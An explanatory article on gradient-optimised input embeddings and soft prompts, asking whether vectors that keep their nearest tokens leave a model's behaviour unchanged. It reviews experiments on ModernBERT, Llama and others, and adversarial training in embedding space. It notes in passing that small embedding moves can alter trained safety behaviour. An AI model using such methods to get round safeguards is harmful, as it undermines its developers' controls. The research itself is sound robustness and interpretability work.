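# Does a Small Movement in Embedding Space Leave a Model's Input Unchanged? Reading Optimised Embeddings and Soft Prompts

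## Token vectors, soft prompts and what "unchanged input" could mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word piece that could come next. Networks compute with numbers, so each piece of the text first becomes a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Most people steer a model by choosing different words, but anyone with access to the model's internals can also change the vectors directly, a little at a time, until the model gives a chosen answer. The resulting vectors usually match no word exactly, so people often interpret them by looking up the nearest words. This assumes that a vector still close to the word it started from should affect the model much as that word does.

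### From text to probabilities

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out in pseudocode the whole computation of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokens are common word segments such as "ing" or "pre". Frequent words like "is" often have their own token, and single characters are also included so that any word can be spelled out. Each token has a number, called its token ID.

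The model then looks up each ID in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token. That row is the token vector. (Phuong and Hutter write these vectors as columns, but the difference is only notation.) Context has no effect at this stage, so "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. ModernBERT, a compact open model, was released in two sizes by Warner, Chaffin and colleagues in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). Its vocabulary has 50,368 entries, including 83 left free for later uses, and each token vector in the larger version holds 1,024 numbers. The table therefore holds about 51.6 million of that version's 395 million numbers.

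Without position information, the network would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The older method adds a second vector to each token vector, based on the token's position in the text. Many newer models, including ModernBERT, use rotary position embedding instead. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) explains that this method builds relative position into the comparison between tokens inside the network and adds nothing to the token vectors. "Token vector" here always means the row of the table, before any position information.

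The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the larger ModernBERT. An attention step in each layer lets positions exchange information. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the other positions, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. It adds the average back into the vector at that position, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Layers also normalise vectors by subtracting the mean of a vector's numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. In GPT-style models a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, while in ModernBERT, which fills in blanks, it can also draw on later ones.

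Finally, the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, again by a dot product, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Some models reuse the transposed embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix.

### Skipping the lookup

The network doesn't use the token IDs after the lookup, so software can skip the table and give the network vectors directly. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes how vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, accepts an array with one vector per position in place of token IDs, for instance when an image encoder has already produced the vectors. The Hugging Face code for ModernBERT has a similar option. SemanticDiff's change log, *Add inputs_embeds param to ModernBertModel*, shows that vectors supplied this way bypass only the table and still go through the layer normalisation that follows it.

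The network accepts any vector of 1,024 numbers as an input vector. Embedding space contains all such vectors, and ModernBERT's vocabulary occupies at most 50,368 points in it. The other points don't correspond to any token, so typing a sentence can't produce them as input vectors.

### Gradient descent on the input

Training a model means adjusting its weights, all the numbers in its matrices, to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Phuong and Hutter give the basic rule as

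θ ← θ − η ∇loss(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, and ∇loss for the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Stepping against the gradient lowers the loss, provided the step is small enough. But the loss depends on the input vectors just as it depends on the weights, and the same software can compute a gradient for them. Holding θ fixed and writing e for the input vectors, the rule becomes

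e ← e − η ∇ₑ loss(e)

Suppose the text is "The soup was far too" and the model puts most of its probability on "hot", while the experimenter wants "cold". The program looks up the token vectors, runs them through the network to get a distribution over next tokens, and compares it with a target distribution that favours "cold". It then works backwards through the network to find whether increasing each number in each input vector would bring the output closer to the target. It shifts all of those numbers slightly in the direction that helps and starts again. After several hundred rounds, the sequence still has the same number of vectors in the same order, and the weights are unchanged. The vectors are now optimised embeddings. Most people replace this plain update rule with a refinement such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each number.

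None of this would work on the tokens themselves, because token IDs are labels with no points between them. Embedding space is continuous, so it contains a point a hundredth of the way from the vector for "hot" to the vector for "cold".

The comparison with the target needs a formula, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a target distribution P and a model distribution Q over the tokens v,

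D(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. With two tokens, a target of 0.9 and 0.1 and a model at 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 (in natural logarithms); with the roles exchanged it is 0.51. Many programs minimise the cross-entropy, −Σᵥ P(v) log Q(v), which differs from the KL divergence by a quantity that depends only on P. Since the target stays fixed, both give the same gradient. If the target puts all its probability on one token, both equal −log Q of that token.

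### Soft prompts and hard prompts

Researchers developed the same procedure into a practical way of adapting large models. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, called their version prompt tuning. They took a text of n tokens, looked up its vectors as usual, and placed p additional vectors in front, so that the network received p + n vectors. Training changed only the p additional vectors, which are called a soft prompt. The same soft prompt is used for every example of a task, whereas the soup vectors are used for a single sentence.

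The loss is the one-token case from above, summed over an answer. For a question x with the desired answer y = y₁ … y_T, a soft prompt P and frozen weights θ, it is

loss(P) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ( yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

averaged over the training examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, use this form, in which the division by T keeps long answers from dominating. A low loss means that the frozen model, given the soft prompt and the question, assigns high probability to each token of the desired answer in turn.

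Soft prompts are attractive because they require training relatively few numbers. For T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, five vectors contain 20,480 numbers. At that model size, Lester and colleagues matched the results of retraining all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, though their standard prompt was longer, at 100 vectors. Zhang and colleagues use 256 vectors of 2,880 numbers each for one of their models, or 737,280 numbers in all, and put them in the system message, the block of instructions that precedes a user's question. A soft prompt can also sit in the middle of a sentence. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) add trained vectors to the vocabulary as new words, then write prompts such as "Sort these numbers using ⟨SORT⟩", where ⟨SORT⟩ stands for the trained vectors.

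Lester and colleagues compared starting a soft prompt from random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, from the vectors of tokens drawn from the 5,000 most common, and from the vectors of the words that the model should give as answers. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes starting from the token vectors of a written text, which the optimiser then moves freely. The starting point affects how the result can be read. It makes sense to ask how far a vector has moved from its original word if it began as the token "science", but not if it began as random numbers.

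A hard prompt, by contrast, is ordinary text. Every vector in it is a row of the embedding matrix, so hard prompts are a very small subset of the possible soft prompts. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, train a separate model to convert soft prompts into hard ones. Replacing each vector with the closest token takes less compute, but it requires a definition of "closest". Lester and colleagues had already listed the nearest tokens to their trained vectors.

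### Three measures of closeness

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, √(Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²). The dot product, p·q = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, is larger when two vectors point in similar directions, but it also scales with their lengths. Cosine similarity, p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖), divides out the lengths to give the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

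These measures can give different nearest tokens, even in two dimensions. An example is a vocabulary of two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (3, 1.5), with the vector p = (1.2, 0.5).

| Measure | p and A | p and B | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (smaller is nearer) | 0.54 | 2.06 | A |
| Cosine similarity (larger is nearer) | 0.923 | 0.998 | B |
| Dot product (larger is nearer) | 1.2 | 4.35 | B |

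The point p is close to A and far from B. But p points in nearly the same direction from the origin as B, about 4 degrees apart, while the angle between p and A is almost 23 degrees. Doubling p to (2.4, 1) leaves its cosine similarities to A and B unchanged, but B becomes the nearer of the two by Euclidean distance, at 0.78 against 1.72 for A.

The dot product is an odd measure of nearness because it favours long vectors. A's dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with B is 3, so by this measure A is not its own nearest token. The measure is still relevant because attention and the final scoring of tokens both use dot products, although attention computes them after learned matrices have transformed the vectors.

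Suppose that an optimised embedding p started at A and has moved 0.54, about a fifth of the 2.5 that separates A from B. Two people could calculate correctly and still disagree about which word p represents, because it is closer to A by Euclidean distance but closer to B by cosine similarity.

### What "unchanged" can mean

Someone who describes an optimised input as essentially unchanged may mean that its nearest token is the same as before. That token is a label for the input, and which token is nearest depends on the measure of closeness and on where the other tokens lie.

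The claim may instead be that the vector has moved little. This is a matter of degree, so the movement has to be compared with some reference distance, such as the typical distance between two tokens. It is also a different claim from the one about the nearest token. In the example with two tokens, a vector that moved from A to (−50, 0) would have moved very far, but its nearest token by Euclidean distance would still be A. A vector near the midpoint between A and B can change its nearest token after a tiny movement.

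The claim may instead be that the model behaves as it did before. The natural test is to compare the model's output distributions on the original and altered vectors. If the KL divergence between them is zero, the predictions are identical. Zhang and colleagues use KL divergence to compare two models, averaging it over every position in an answer. A looser test checks only whether the most probable token is the same, so it can miss a large shift in the probabilities. Both tests depend on the whole input and the whole network, whereas nearest tokens and distances are computed for one vector at a time, without using the network's layers.

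A model's behaviour can stay the same while a vector moves far. ModernBERT normalises its token vectors directly after the lookup. Doubling a vector doubles both its mean and its standard deviation, so normalisation cancels the change and the layers receive the same input, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Reading optimised embeddings through their nearest words depends on a different claim, that a vector which has kept its nearest token, or has moved only a short way, also leaves the model's behaviour roughly as it was. The definitions don't guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

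## Changing a model's answer by moving its input vectors a short way

One way to test whether a small movement leaves an input unchanged is to move a sentence's vectors until the model gives the answer it gives for a different sentence, then measure how far they moved. Pena did this with ModernBERT-large in *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings*, a blog post with code. The model completes "The animal that says bark is a ____" with "dog", and answers "horse" when "neigh" replaces "bark". Pena took the model's distribution for the "neigh" sentence as the target and used gradient descent to adjust the vectors of the "bark" sentence.

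### Turning a dog into a horse

Before moving anything, Pena looked at the gradient. Its length at each position gives how quickly the loss would change for a small step there. A person turning the one sentence into the other would change "bark", the only word that differs. But the three longest gradients were at "says", "dog" and "animal". ("Dog" isn't in the sentence, so it is presumably a label for the blank.)

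Pena then looked for the token whose vector best aligns with the gradient, and for the token whose direction from "bark" best aligns with it. Both searches gave the same list, and Pena called the early signs mixed. The gradients were almost at right angles to the original token vectors, with a cosine of about −0.01, so subtracting "bark" from every candidate hardly changed the dot products. The sign may also be wrong. Descent steps against the gradient, but the code in the post computes the gradient itself, so unless Pena reversed it elsewhere, both searches listed tokens that the optimiser would move away from.

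Adam brought the model's prediction close to the target, and after 500 steps the vector for "bark" had moved a Euclidean distance of about 0.8. The vector for "neigh" lies about 2.5 away. "Bark" was still the nearest token to the moved vector by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, and it remained so after 10,000 steps. Reading that position by its nearest token would therefore still give "bark", although the model was now answering as it does for "neigh".

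### Where the movement went

There is some sign of "neigh" in the result. The vector had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token in the vocabulary, but the cosine between its movement and the straight line from "bark" to "neigh" was only about 0.3, an angle of 73 degrees. The part of the movement that points at "neigh" is therefore

0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

and the part at right angles to that line is √(0.8² − 0.24²) = 0.76. The distance that remains to "neigh" is

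√( (2.5 − 0.24)² + 0.76² ) ≈ 2.39

so a movement of 0.8 brought the vector only about 0.11 closer. Had it gone straight there, the remaining distance would have been 1.7.

A cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.03. The optimiser therefore did make some use of the direction that a person would have chosen, towards "neigh". But that direction accounts for only 9% of the movement's squared length (0.3² = 0.09).

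The unchanged nearest token is less informative than it looks. After a move of 0.8 in any direction, a vector that began at "bark" is 0.8 from "bark" and at least 1.7 from "neigh". A vector that starts on a token and moves less than half the distance to the closest other token keeps the same nearest token by Euclidean distance, whatever effect the move has on the model. So if no other token lies within 1.6 of "bark", then "bark" remains the nearest token whichever direction the optimiser chooses.

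Whether 0.8 is a short distance is also debatable. It is almost a third of the distance from "bark" to "neigh", and Pena let every ordinary token move, holding only the special ones fixed. Small shifts in every word can add up to a large movement of the whole sentence. If each of the sentence's seven words is one token and each had moved 0.8, the combined movement would be 0.8 × √7 ≈ 2.1. Replacing "bark" with "neigh" and leaving the other words alone moves the input 2.5, which isn't much more. The 2.1 is an illustration, since Pena described "bark" as a bit of an outlier and the other words may have moved less.

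### More sentences, random starting points and a second model

Pena repeated the procedure on 64 examples. The KL divergence from the target approached zero, and the total distance moved typically levelled off with more steps. No token stood out as mainly responsible for the change in output, since each showed a similar spread of small changes across its coordinates. The movement towards "neigh" may therefore be specific to the first example, which Pena called contrived.

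All of these runs started from a real sentence, which may already lie close to other real sentences. To remove that advantage, Pena fitted an ellipsoid to the overall spread of ModernBERT's token vectors and replaced the input with random points drawn from it. Optimisation again reached the target, and no vector moved far enough to change its nearest token.

Most current language models predict the next token instead of filling in blanks as ModernBERT does. The longer version of *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* therefore adds a run on Llama-3.2-1B, a small next-token model from Meta. Pena optimised 64 sequences of random vectors, of various lengths, until the model's predictions closely matched those it makes after "The animal that says 'neigh' is a". The average KL divergence fell below 0.01 in fewer than 1,000 steps. Pinsker's inequality limits the share of probability on which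 two distributions disagree to √(KL/2), so on average at most 7% of the probability was on the wrong tokens.

This time the nearest tokens did change, from one meaningless sequence to another. Pena was unsure why and wondered whether rarely used "junk" tokens are distributed differently. A simpler explanation is that the vectors started at random points. A move of length m changes the distance to any token by at most m, so the nearest token can change only if the second-nearest was less than 2m further away. A vector that starts on a token is usually far from every other token, but a random point may be almost equally far from many tokens, so a tiny move can change which is nearest. This would explain the Llama result but not why ModernBERT's random vectors kept their nearest tokens. Measuring how much further away the second-nearest token was at each starting point would help to test this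 explanation.

Pena described the Llama movements as small too, partly because nearly every coordinate changed by less than 0.02. But small changes in many coordinates can add up to a large movement. The model's settings file on Hugging Face lists 2,048 coordinates per vector, so a change of 0.02 in each would move the vector by 0.02 × √2,048 ≈ 0.9. The same file lists 0.02 as the spread of the random starting weights, so an untrained token vector would also be about 0.9 long. A move at the top of Pena's range could therefore be as long as the vector itself. Training changes these lengths, and Pena doesn't report them for the trained model.

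A vector's length matters because the network rescales its vectors. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says that this kind of model divides a vector by its length before each sublayer, which keeps the direction and makes the network less sensitive to length. A move of 0.5 turns a vector of length 1 much further than a vector of length 10. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained models with random noise at 0.33 times the typical size of the token vectors, which they called comparable but a bit smaller.

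Pena's other comparison is more useful. It found that the distances moved were shorter than the distances between 1,000 random pairs of Llama's token vectors. However, the Llama code adds a penalty on the average size of the coordinates, which may have affected how far the vectors moved. The penalty pulls them towards zero, which can lengthen or shorten their path to a solution. Its weight is adjustable, and Pena doesn't state the value used.

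### The argument from free coordinates

Pena attributes this to the optimisation being "overparameterized", meaning that it has far more numbers to adjust than it needs. Pena therefore conjectures that inputs giving almost zero loss lie close to every starting point, and that gradient descent can reach them from anywhere because there are almost no local minima, places where every small step makes the loss worse although better solutions exist further away. The third conjecture is that these inputs form one vast connected set, only a tiny fraction of which would read sensibly as nearest tokens. If so, we shouldn't expect the vector for "bark" to arrive at "neigh", because "neigh" is only one point in a vast set of inputs that work equally well.

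Ten tokens of width 1,024 give the optimiser 10,240 free numbers. The target has 50,368 probabilities, but ModernBERT computes all of them from a single vector of 1,024 numbers at the blank, so an input that reproduces this vector reproduces the whole distribution. The optimiser therefore has at most 1,024 conditions to satisfy. If the conditions are independent and a solution exists, the solutions around it form a set with about 9,200 dimensions. The seven words of the "bark" sentence give 7,168 free numbers, seven times the number of conditions. A solution exists in that case, because putting in the vector for "neigh" gives the target exactly.

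This supports the claim that the set of solutions is vast, but it doesn't show that any of them are close to the starting point. Suppose the only condition on 10,240 numbers were that the first equal one million. The solutions would fill 10,239 dimensions, yet all of them would be at least a million away from the origin. The distance to the nearest solution also depends on how strongly the model's output responds to a small movement, which can't be determined by counting coordinates.

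Random points in a high-dimensional space lie at nearly equal distances from each other, and if each coordinate keeps the same spread, those distances grow as coordinates are added. Pena treats closeness as uncontroversial on the mistaken ground that in such a space "all points become 'close'". The evidence for nearby solutions therefore comes from the experiment, in which vectors from many starting points reached the target after short moves.

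The other conjectures have less evidence. Reaching the target from 64 starting points fits the idea that local minima are rare, but the sample is small, and the runs aimed at one output position in two small models. Nothing in the post tests whether the solutions are connected. A test would look for a path between two optimised inputs for the same target along which the loss stays low. Moving only the vector for "bark" would be a harder test of the counting argument, because there would be only 1,024 free numbers to meet up to 1,024 conditions.

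Some related work sets more conditions. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (2024) describes starting from random embeddings and optimising them until the activations of a chosen hidden layer match those that a real text produces. The target includes a vector for every position in the text, so it sets about as many conditions as there are free numbers. If too few conditions were the whole explanation, a good match should lead back to something like the original text. *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings* reports such an attempt with the first layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. After 500 steps, the cosine similarity between the two outputs was 0.96, but the optimised embeddings still decoded to nonsense. However, 0.96 is not an exact match, and many quite different inputs may fit within that tolerance. A KL divergence of just under 0.01 also leaves some tolerance.

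Pena tried to steer the optimiser towards readable solutions by penalising large coordinates, distance from each vector to its nearest token, and attention spread thinly over many positions. None of these penalties worked particularly well. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), which adjusted embeddings to activate a single neuron as strongly as possible, had already warned that the best vectors need not be close to those of any real words.

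### Larger models and practical tasks

Other researchers, working towards practical aims, have since also found that a model's behaviour can change while the tokens nearest its input vectors stay the same. Their results add to the blog post, which would be weak evidence on its own because it reports one author's work on two small models.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, wanted language models to produce less toxic text. They moved the vectors of each prompt until an outside scoring service, Perspective API, rated the model's continuation as acceptable. No gradient can pass through such a service, so they estimated one. They added random noise U to the prompt's vectors X, measured how much the toxicity score Φ changed, and averaged the noise with those changes as weights:

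g = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X) ] / μ · Uᵢ

where μ sets the size of the noise and N the number of trials. Sixteen trials were enough for Llama 3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates. They also tested Qwen3-4B, Gemma 2-2B and GPT-2 Large.

GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in three attempts for 63.9% of 1,199 difficult prompts. Moving the input vectors reduced this to 0.3%. The text became somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity, which is higher when another model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 4.13 to 5.53. In every trial on every prompt, the moved vectors still decoded to exactly the original tokens.

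Some of that agreement comes from the design. The method stops as soon as the score is low enough, which takes about three steps on average for GPT-2. If a prompt's embedding turns too far from the original, the method pulls it back to a fixed limit of cosine similarity. The experiment therefore can't show where an unrestricted optimiser would end up. It does show that, in models several times the size of Pena's, behaviour can change a lot without any change in the decoded text. The target was also easier than Pena's, since any harmless continuation was acceptable.

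Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedGrad*, set no such limit on the angle. They took the vectors of a written instruction, "please reason step by step" followed by a request to put the final answer in a box, and trained them on labelled mathematics problems while keeping the model frozen. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 14.74% of the problems in Math500, a standard set, with the original vectors and 58.96% with the trained ones. The 7-billion-weight version improved less, from 56.18% to 65.34%. The best-matching token for every trained vector was still the original one.

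Hou and colleagues' calculation doesn't show that the prompt has kept its meaning, as they infer, or that it is more than 95% similar to the original wording, as they describe it. They took the dot product of each trained vector with every token vector and passed the results through a softmax, which gave the original token a share above 0.95. This shows that the original token scored well above the others, but it doesn't measure how far the vector moved. A token can keep such a lead while the vector changes a great deal. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, the soft-prompt vectors of five models had mostly kept their starting token as the nearest one, although their median cosine similarity to it had dropped to between 0.25 and 0.34.

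The mathematics result also makes it hard to accept that the prompt "kept its meaning". Before training, the smaller model often repeated its last phrase until it ran out of space. Hou and colleagues saw this in over two-thirds of its failed solutions, or more than half of all the problems. After training, the loops nearly disappeared. Much of the 44-point gain may therefore come from vectors that stop the model repeating itself, although "please reason step by step" contains nothing about repetition.

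## Why a short move can have a large effect

In the experiments so far, input vectors moved too little to change their nearest words but far enough to change the model's answer. A sentence's embeddings contain thousands of numbers, and an optimiser can find a direction in which changes to nearly all of them push the output the same way. Most other movements of the same length have very little effect, so a model that changes its answer after a small optimised movement can still give the same answer under random noise.

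### A chosen step and a random step

Placing all the vectors of an input end to end turns a sentence of ten tokens, each of width 1,024, into one point e with n = 10,240 coordinates. Let g be the gradient of the loss at that point. A small movement δ changes the loss by approximately

loss(e + δ) − loss(e) ≈ g·δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos α

where α is the angle between the movement and the gradient. This first-order estimate treats the loss as an even slope around e. For a movement of length ε, the largest possible change is ε‖g‖, which happens when δ points straight up or straight down the slope.

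Now suppose that the direction is random. A random vector of length 1 has squared coordinates that add up to 1, and since no coordinate is special, each of them averages 1/n. This is true however the axes are turned, including when one axis points along g. The average of cos² α is therefore 1/n as well, and a random step typically changes the loss by

ε‖g‖ / √n

The square root of 10,240 is about 101, so the random step has about 1/100 of the effect of the chosen step. It is also as likely to raise the loss as to lower it.

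A made-up gradient shows where the factor comes from. Suppose every coordinate of g is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the optimiser shifts every coordinate by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the loss. Each shift lowers the loss by 0.0001, and together they lower it by 10,240 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.02. If the loss is −log Q of a target token, that makes the token 2.8 times as probable, though each of the ten vectors has moved only 0.32. If the direction of each shift is random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.01.

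Moving towards a particular word is usually a poor choice for the same reason. If the directions from "bark" to all of ModernBERT's other tokens were random, the best aligned of them would have a cosine of only about 0.13 with the gradient at that position. Real token vectors aren't random, and in the "bark" experiment the movement aligned with "neigh" better than this. But an optimiser that can move in any direction is still unlikely to move towards a word.

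### Where the estimate breaks down

The gradient changes as the input moves, so the first-order estimate gets worse with distance. The next term in the expansion corrects for this:

loss(e + δ) − loss(e) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction. For a step of length ε along a unit vector u, the curvature is c = uᵀHu and the correction is ½ε²c. Doubling the step doubles the first-order term but quadruples the correction. Along the gradient g, the two are equally large when ε = 2‖g‖/|c|, and the first-order estimate becomes unreliable at much smaller steps.

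Gradient descent accounts for curvature by recomputing the gradient after every short step. The first-order estimate therefore explains why each step is efficient, but it can't predict where 500 steps will end up. It also implies that the loss keeps falling forever, whereas a KL divergence can't go below zero.

Curvature is especially important when measuring how far a model's output has moved from its original output. The KL divergence between the two starts at zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is zero and the first-order term disappears. For small movements, the divergence grows with ε², at a rate that depends on the direction. ModernBERT's prediction depends on only 1,024 numbers at the blank, so at most 1,024 independent directions out of the 10,240 can have any curvature in this sense. The most sensitive direction must therefore have at least ten times the average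 curvature, and may have far more.

### Noise on every token

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, tested how steady models are when their token vectors move randomly. They added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate, to every token vector in a question and the model's written answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, this moves each vector by about 0.06. They repeated the test 20 times and recorded how much the log probability of each answer token varied.

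Their first-order analysis gives a variance of about σ²‖g‖², where g is now the gradient of that token's log probability. This is equivalent to the random-step formula, because noise of size σ in each of n coordinates has a typical length of ε = σ√n, so ε‖g‖/√n equals σ‖g‖. When σ is small, the variation under noise therefore estimates the gradient's length for each token in the answer.

Most tokens kept nearly the same probability. When Wen and colleagues let the model continue from the perturbed text, they found the continuations coherent and on topic, though they support this with worked examples instead of a count. In one example, a puzzle about football players who swap positions, Llama wrote that Claire "is now left midfielder" when she should have been right midfielder. Noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of "right" from 0.222 to 0.295. The probability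 of "At", which opened a later sentence, hardly changed, from 0.252 to 0.248. It was low only because "After" or "Now" would have done just as well.

The sensitive tokens often marked places where the reasoning went wrong. Among 300 of Llama's mathematics answers that contained an error, the most sensitive 10% of steps included the first wrong step in 40% of cases. Ranking the steps by their least probable token found it in only 19%. GPT-5.6 identified the first wrong steps, and human checkers agreed with it on 93.9% of the 180 answers they examined across the mathematics and logic tasks. The method can miss mistakes that a model makes confidently. In one of Qwen's answers, several harmless tokens were more sensitive than the first incorrect one.

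Wen and colleagues also tried a chosen movement. They shifted every coordinate by 0.0001, a tenth of the noise level, in the direction that made the whole answer less probable. The share of first errors found rose from 40% to 45%, with one step in place of 20 rounds of noise. For a question and answer totalling 500 tokens, the first-order estimate suggests that this smaller movement would change the answer's total log probability roughly 100 times as much as the noise typically does. (This assumes that the gradient's coordinates follow a bell curve.)

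Coherent text under noise of 0.001 therefore doesn't show that a model would withstand a chosen movement of the same length. It also doesn't show that the model would withstand much stronger noise, because Wen and colleagues deliberately kept both movements very small.

### Training models to withstand chosen movements

The contrast between noise and chosen directions is older than today's language models. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) used it to train better text classifiers in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Their main test was classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time.

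At each training step, they computed the gradient g of the log probability of the correct label and moved the review's word vectors by

r = −ε g / ‖g‖

Miyato and colleagues shifted the word vectors by the movement of length ε that, to first order, increases the loss most. They then adjusted the network's weights so that it would still give the correct label, a method called adversarial training. Because a network could reduce the effect of a fixed-length movement by making all of its word vectors very large, they rescaled the vectors to a standard spread.

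The rescaling also shows how short the movements were. An average review had 239 words with 256 coordinates each, or 61,184 numbers. Each coordinate has a typical size of 1, so the whole review is a vector of length about 247. Miyato and colleagues found that a movement of length 5, about 2% of that, worked very well. By the first-order estimate, a random movement of the same length would have about 1/247 of the effect of the chosen one.

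They also used reviews without labels, in a variant called virtual adversarial training. For these, they looked for the movement that most changes the model's own prediction, measured by KL divergence. The gradient of that divergence is zero at the starting point, so they first added a small random vector and computed the gradient there. That gradient leans towards the directions in which the divergence curves most. For comparison, they trained other networks with random noise in place of the chosen movements.

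| Training method in Miyato and colleagues | Reviews moved during training | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No added movement | none | 7.39% |
| Random noise | labelled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | labelled | 6.21% |
| Random noise | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

On labelled reviews alone, noise lowered the error by 0.19 percentage points and chosen movements lowered it by 1.18. This advantage is much smaller than a factor of 247, but error after training doesn't measure how much each movement changed the loss. Chosen movements also didn't always help. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets with few labels, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%.

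Adversarial training also changed the word vectors. In the ordinary network, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" by cosine similarity, because both words appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth. Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training requires that a small movement not reverse the verdict on a film, so words that imply opposite verdicts can't stay so close together.

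Miyato and colleagues didn't present their method as protection against attackers, who can usually only type text. The moved vectors couldn't be read as text, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) tried to fix in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*. They allowed each vector to move only in directions that lead towards existing words, so that a movement could be read as replacing one word with another. They reported that classification was as good as before or better. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes this restriction as the main difference from the earlier method, which could move vectors in any direction.

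Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, further restricted the directions to those towards nearby words with the highest cosine similarity. They also discarded any movement below a set length, so that only a few words in each text changed.

These restrictions make a movement readable by ruling out most of the directions an unrestricted optimiser could use. The reading is still approximate, because a vector moved a tenth of the way to "awful" doesn't necessarily have a tenth of that word's effect on the model. The results also concern classifiers that these researchers trained for the purpose. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee the same steadiness, and small changes to embeddings can also alter a model's trained safety behaviour.

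### From layer to layer

The gradient is long in some directions and short in others partly because a movement passes through many layers. To first order, each layer multiplies the movement by a matrix, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. If each of ModernBERT-large's 28 layers stretched one movement by 10% and shrank another by 10%, the first would end at about 14 times its original length and the second at about a twentieth, a ratio of about 276. Real layers also turn the movement and spread it to other positions through attention, so no single direction grows this steadily.

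In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) tracked small input changes through BERT, an older fill-in-the-blank model given extra training on IMDB reviews. They replaced one token at a time with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. For each of 500 reviews, they kept the five replacements that shifted the input embedding least, most of which involved punctuation or numbers. They then measured the Euclidean distance between the original and altered reviews at each of the 12 layers.

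The average distance grew with depth until the last layer, where it fell. It also varied more between replacements in the deeper layers. Conti and colleagues suggest that the last layer behaves differently because the extra training adapted it to judging reviews. They didn't divide the distance by the length of the vectors at each layer, so some of the growth may only reflect longer vectors. In a separate test, replacing rare tokens shifted the embedding more than replacing common ones, perhaps because rare tokens have fewer close substitutes.

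They also looked up the vocabulary token nearest to the vector at each layer. For the word "ashamed" in one review, the nearest token was still "ashamed" at layer 9. At layer 10 it was the marker that closes a text, and by layer 12 the next nearest tokens were "2005" and "courses". Drawing on earlier work by Brunner and colleagues, Conti and colleagues point out that a vector can be traceable to its original token without carrying the same information. By layer 9, for instance, attention has mixed in information from the rest of the review, even though the nearest token is still "ashamed".

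Swapping a token for its nearest neighbour is the smallest change that ordinary text allows, but it can still move the embedding much further than an optimiser needs to. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied larger edits in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways, including typing errors, shuffled tokens, synonyms and random tokens, and measured the effects on four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models.

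Output measures alone did not fully show the effect of an edit. When 30% of the tokens or words were replaced at random, the smallest GPT-2 changed its generated text by a similar amount, with edit distances of 0.58 for tokens and 0.57 for words. But its average loss per token rose from 3.92 on clean text to 8.57 with random tokens and 7.38 with random words. The internal measures also ranked the six kinds of edit somewhat differently from the output measures. Typing errors change how the tokeniser divides a text, so some of the internal differences come from tokens that no longer line up.

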